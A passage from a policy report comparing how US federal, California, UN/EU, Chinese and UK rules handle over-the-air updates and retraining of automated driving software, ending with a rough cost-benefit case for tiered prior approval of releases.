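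For one of the seven changes, an ordinary passenger car must drive 25,000 test miles throughout the intended operational design domain. The company must also describe an updated safety case that covers "artificial intelligence safety" as a separate subject. The department can consult outside experts. If the car needs no driver, the department must wait at least 30 days after a public notice before approving the change. A release that lets robotaxis use a new type of road therefore could not reach them within a week.

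Retraining may still require a manufacturer to notify the California DMV. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the system's life. The department can also suspend a permit if a manufacturer doesn't report changes to its application information within ten business days. A manufacturer might therefore have to report retraining that makes the safety case on file inaccurate, but the rules don't state this directly. Even then, the department would receive a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, because it decided not to require all the evidence.

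For privately owned driverless cars, by contrast, the manufacturer must not let the system drive until the car has the available updates that the manufacturer has "fully validated and released". This protects people from owners who ignore a safety fix, but it also makes an update compulsory based on the manufacturer's own validation, even if the update contains an undiscovered regression.

None of these requirements apply to a supervised system, because the definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes vehicles whose software needs a human to monitor it. Tesla can therefore send version 15 to private owners in California without a deployment permit, although the same software drives the robotaxis in Texas.

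The department has more power once something has gone wrong. It can reduce a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in each car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. It applied that standard when it banned Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also mentions limits on speed and weather. To have a restriction lifted, the company must send data describing how it has dealt with the problem.

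Information also now reaches the department faster. A company must send it a copy of any federal defect report on the day of filing. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. Such notices can reveal faults that cause no crash. The department can then demand the software version and a list of similar incidents, which would help it trace a fault to a software release.

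The department can immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system, which gives companies a reason to put off the recall decision. A company may lose the use of the affected cars if it reports a defect before it has a remedy, and presumably runs less risk if it repairs them all first.

### UN and European rules

European countries use type approval. Before a manufacturer can sell a model, an authority or a technical service working for it checks an example and its supporting documents, and the approval then covers every car of that type. Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations agreed under a 1958 treaty. The EU builds these into its own system, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal to update it. The United States is not a party to the treaty.

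UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs vehicle software updates. The manufacturer must first have an authority audit its software update management system, which is the set of procedures it uses to identify, test, record and deliver updates. For each update, the manufacturer then assesses whether the change affects anything the type approval covers. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can install the update without asking the authority, but it must keep a record and inform the car's user. If the change may affect approved performance or make the approval documents inaccurate, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which can confirm the existing approval, extend it or require a new one.

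Under the regulation, manufacturers assess an update by its effect on the approved vehicle, whether engineers changed a rule by hand or retrained a network. This works reasonably well when the update changes only a separate part, such as the music player. After retraining a single driving network, a manufacturer may judge in good faith that the release still performs as approved, even though it has introduced some negative flips (cases the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong). Because the manufacturer makes the first assessment, an authority that never receives the release cannot correct a mistaken assessment.

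The EU has separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In a recital to the rules, the European Commission reasons that performance requirements and tests are not enough on their own because driving systems are so complex. Manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk during its lifetime and run a safety management system.

A broader UN regulation, draft Regulation No. 185 on the approval of automated driving systems, had not taken effect as of early December 2026 but could do so at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. Supervised systems come under a different UN regulation.

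The new regulation follows the same approach as the global one that countries voted for in June, which exists because the United States and some other countries don't use type approval. Both rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers will need audited safety management for the system's whole life and must show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026). After deployment, they must monitor performance continuously. Under the draft global regulation, they must also report "critical and significant occurrences" and equip cars to record safety data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

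The negotiators have not yet settled how to regulate retraining. In May 2026 they still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In October the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, model development, tests and control of changes. One stated purpose is to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. Japan wants the group to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, because outsiders struggle to see why such a network made a decision, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident.

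These two proposals could conflict. An audit can establish that a company keeps good records and tests every release, which matters because a company with poor procedures is more likely to release poor software. But an audit cannot establish that a particular release waits for a school bus. If investigators also struggle to explain a network's failures, as Japan fears, that is another reason to examine each release's results as well as the procedures behind it.

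Monitoring might catch what an audit misses if it uses warning signs that come before crashes. The European Commission told the same group about a test on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. If the score has its usual meaning, random guessing would score 0.5, and the distance measure would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

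That is good enough to make a regulator look more closely at a release, but it produces many false alarms because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches, and there is one crash for every 100,000 normal stretches. It would flag about 20,000 normal stretches for each crash. The measures also do not detect a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane with no vehicle ahead.

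The Commission has also proposed that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures of a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan would presumably have to cover events like San Francisco's power outage, when Waymo's requests for remote assistance piled up.

### China: filing, validation and limits on customer testing

China's rules come closest to requiring scrutiny of an update before its release, and they also cover supervised systems. On 25 February 2025, China's industry ministry (MIIT) and its market regulator, which handles recalls, issued a joint notice on driver assistance and over-the-air updates. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law firm's summary, describes the aim as better control of both product admission and recalls. The notice took effect when the authorities published it three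 days later, according to the German testing company TÜV Rheinland's bulletin *China*.

Under the notice, companies have to file online updates with the authorities. SMM, a Chinese market news service, reported that officials met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and a government centre on 16 April 2025 and told them to test driver assistance fully and to make clear what each function can and cannot do. The rules for driverless cars were already stricter. A 2022 MIIT notice requires the ministry's approval for updates that involve automated driving at Level 3 or above, which covers systems that do the driving themselves, even if some can still ask a person to take over.

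In China, the company in the example might be able to release the retrained network next week if the network assists a driver and the company has validated and filed the release. If the network drives alone, the company would have to wait for the ministry's approval.

Officials also objected to using customers as testers. CarNewsChina's *China's MIIT tightens regulations on autonomous driving features, banning key functions* (2025) describes a document from the April meeting which stated that public tests with thousands or tens of thousands of users "must go through official approval channels". Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, had earlier recruited a thousand customers to try its driving features. The document circulated within the industry, so it is weaker evidence of the law than a published regulation. If it reflects how the ministry acts, carmakers may still test with customers,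 but a scheme like Tesla's Early Access Program would need approval before any volunteer received the software.

In August 2025 the market regulator went further with draft rules that would bar companies from releasing an update without filing it, sending users a version without thorough testing, or using an update to conceal a defect, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. The last prohibition addresses a problem with over-the-air updates everywhere, which is that a company can fix a dangerous fault in an update it describes as routine without anyone outside learning that the fault existed. The draft indicates what the regulator wants, but it is not binding.

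China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems will take effect on 1 January 2027. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that it covers systems that keep to one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route, and sets requirements for functions, data recording and user training. Officials completed a draft in April that applied to cars, buses and trucks and set out a framework for design, testing and type approval, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. China is also preparing a national regulation for automated driving systems. Its delegate told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

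### United Kingdom: an Act still waiting for its details

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, including after every software change, so it could not defend a bad release by arguing that the vehicle was authorised with an earlier one.

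The Act does not list the software changes that need a fresh authorisation. It leaves much of the detail to regulations and to the conditions of each authorisation. It is clearer about enforcement, allowing the transport secretary to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, fine a company, or order it to correct a failure. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish yearly reports.

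In June 2025 the government said it would allow small taxi and bus services under separate permits from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, a company with a retrained network in December 2026 could not yet have a full authorisation, and the update rules that will matter most to it are still to come.

### The five systems compared

| | Approval before release | Notice to the regulator | Retraining treated as a change | Power to stop a rollout | Public disclosure |
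|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | None | Safety defects and certain crashes | Not in itself | NHTSA can order a recall | Recall reports |
| California, driverless cars | For seven listed changes | Copies of defect and crash reports; quarterly data | Only if it brings one of the seven changes | Immediate restriction or suspension | Notice of driverless permit applications |
| UN and EU rules | If the update affects the type approval | Through the approval process; No. 185 would add reports from service | Depends on its effect | Authorities can withdraw approval | Users must hear about updates |
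| China | Ministry approval at Level 3 and above | Filing before online updates | Yes, when it arrives as an online update | Regulators can order recalls | Recall notices |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation of the vehicle; update rules incomplete | Left largely to regulations | Not settled in the Act | Suspension or withdrawal | Yearly performance reports |

None of the five requires a company to publish how a new release scored against the old one. The closest equivalent is a recall report, which is required only after a failure.

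### Prior approval and urgent fixes

The main argument for approval before release is that a software mistake can reach a whole fleet in days, whereas a mechanic's mistake affects one car. Other road users also can't refuse a release, and the company, unlike an outside reviewer, has a financial interest in releasing early.

Carmakers object mainly to the delay. Their American trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), complained that a draft of California's rules set no deadline for the department to approve an application. The final rules give the department 30 business days to check whether an application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections, but still set no general deadline for a decision. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, called some of the triggers, such as adding a few local roads, arbitrary and objected to a requirement of 250,000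 further test miles. In the adopted text, that figure applies to heavy trucks. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, advises companies to allow for the extra miles, safety-case work and waiting time when they plan technical changes.

A rough calculation shows when the delay matters. Let h be the number of harmful events per week that the new release would prevent, and D the number of weeks that approval takes. Let q be the chance that the release contains a new fault, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and B the number of events the fault would otherwise cause. Approval reduces harm if

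q × c × B > h × D

Austin's schools counted about 1.5 illegal passings a week before Waymo's hotfix, so a four-week review would have allowed about six more. If one release in 20 has a new fault, the reviewer catches half of these faults, and each would cause 12 events (the number of citations Waymo linked to its August release), a review prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.3 events. Under these assumptions, reviewing the hotfix would have allowed about 20 times as many events as it prevented. For a routine release that prevents one event every two years, a four-week delay would allow only about 0.04 events, so the review would be worthwhile.

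The figures for q and c are invented, and supporters of prior approval should worry more about c. A regulator that relies on the company's own test results will miss whatever those tests miss. Waymo's release process had twelve criteria and three levels of review, and the August release still passed. Regulators would need their own test scenes, kept secret from developers, and staff who can quickly run new software against them. Without these, approval delays releases by weeks and catches few problems. It may also encourage companies to save up many changes for one large release, which is harder to test than several small ones.

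The objection about delay also has a weakness, because it assumes that the cars keep driving with the known fault while they wait. A robotaxi company can take its cars off flooded roads or freeways the same day, which brings h close to zero. Waiting then means lost rides and whatever extra risk passengers run in human-driven cars. For private cars, the maker could switch off the affected function, though 1.74 million subscribers would accept this less readily than a fleet manager would.

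The best compromise is probably to set different rules for different kinds of release. Urgent fixes should go out at once, with notice to the regulator the same day and restrictions on the cars until the updated software has driven some miles. Releases that let the cars drive on new roads, in new weather or at new hours should need approval, as they do in California. For routine retraining, a company could file the old and new results on a common set of scenes, including every negative flip that might have injured someone, then wait a week or two before extending the release beyond the first cars. The regulator would also have to define "urgent fix", because otherwise companies would soon call most of their releases urgent.
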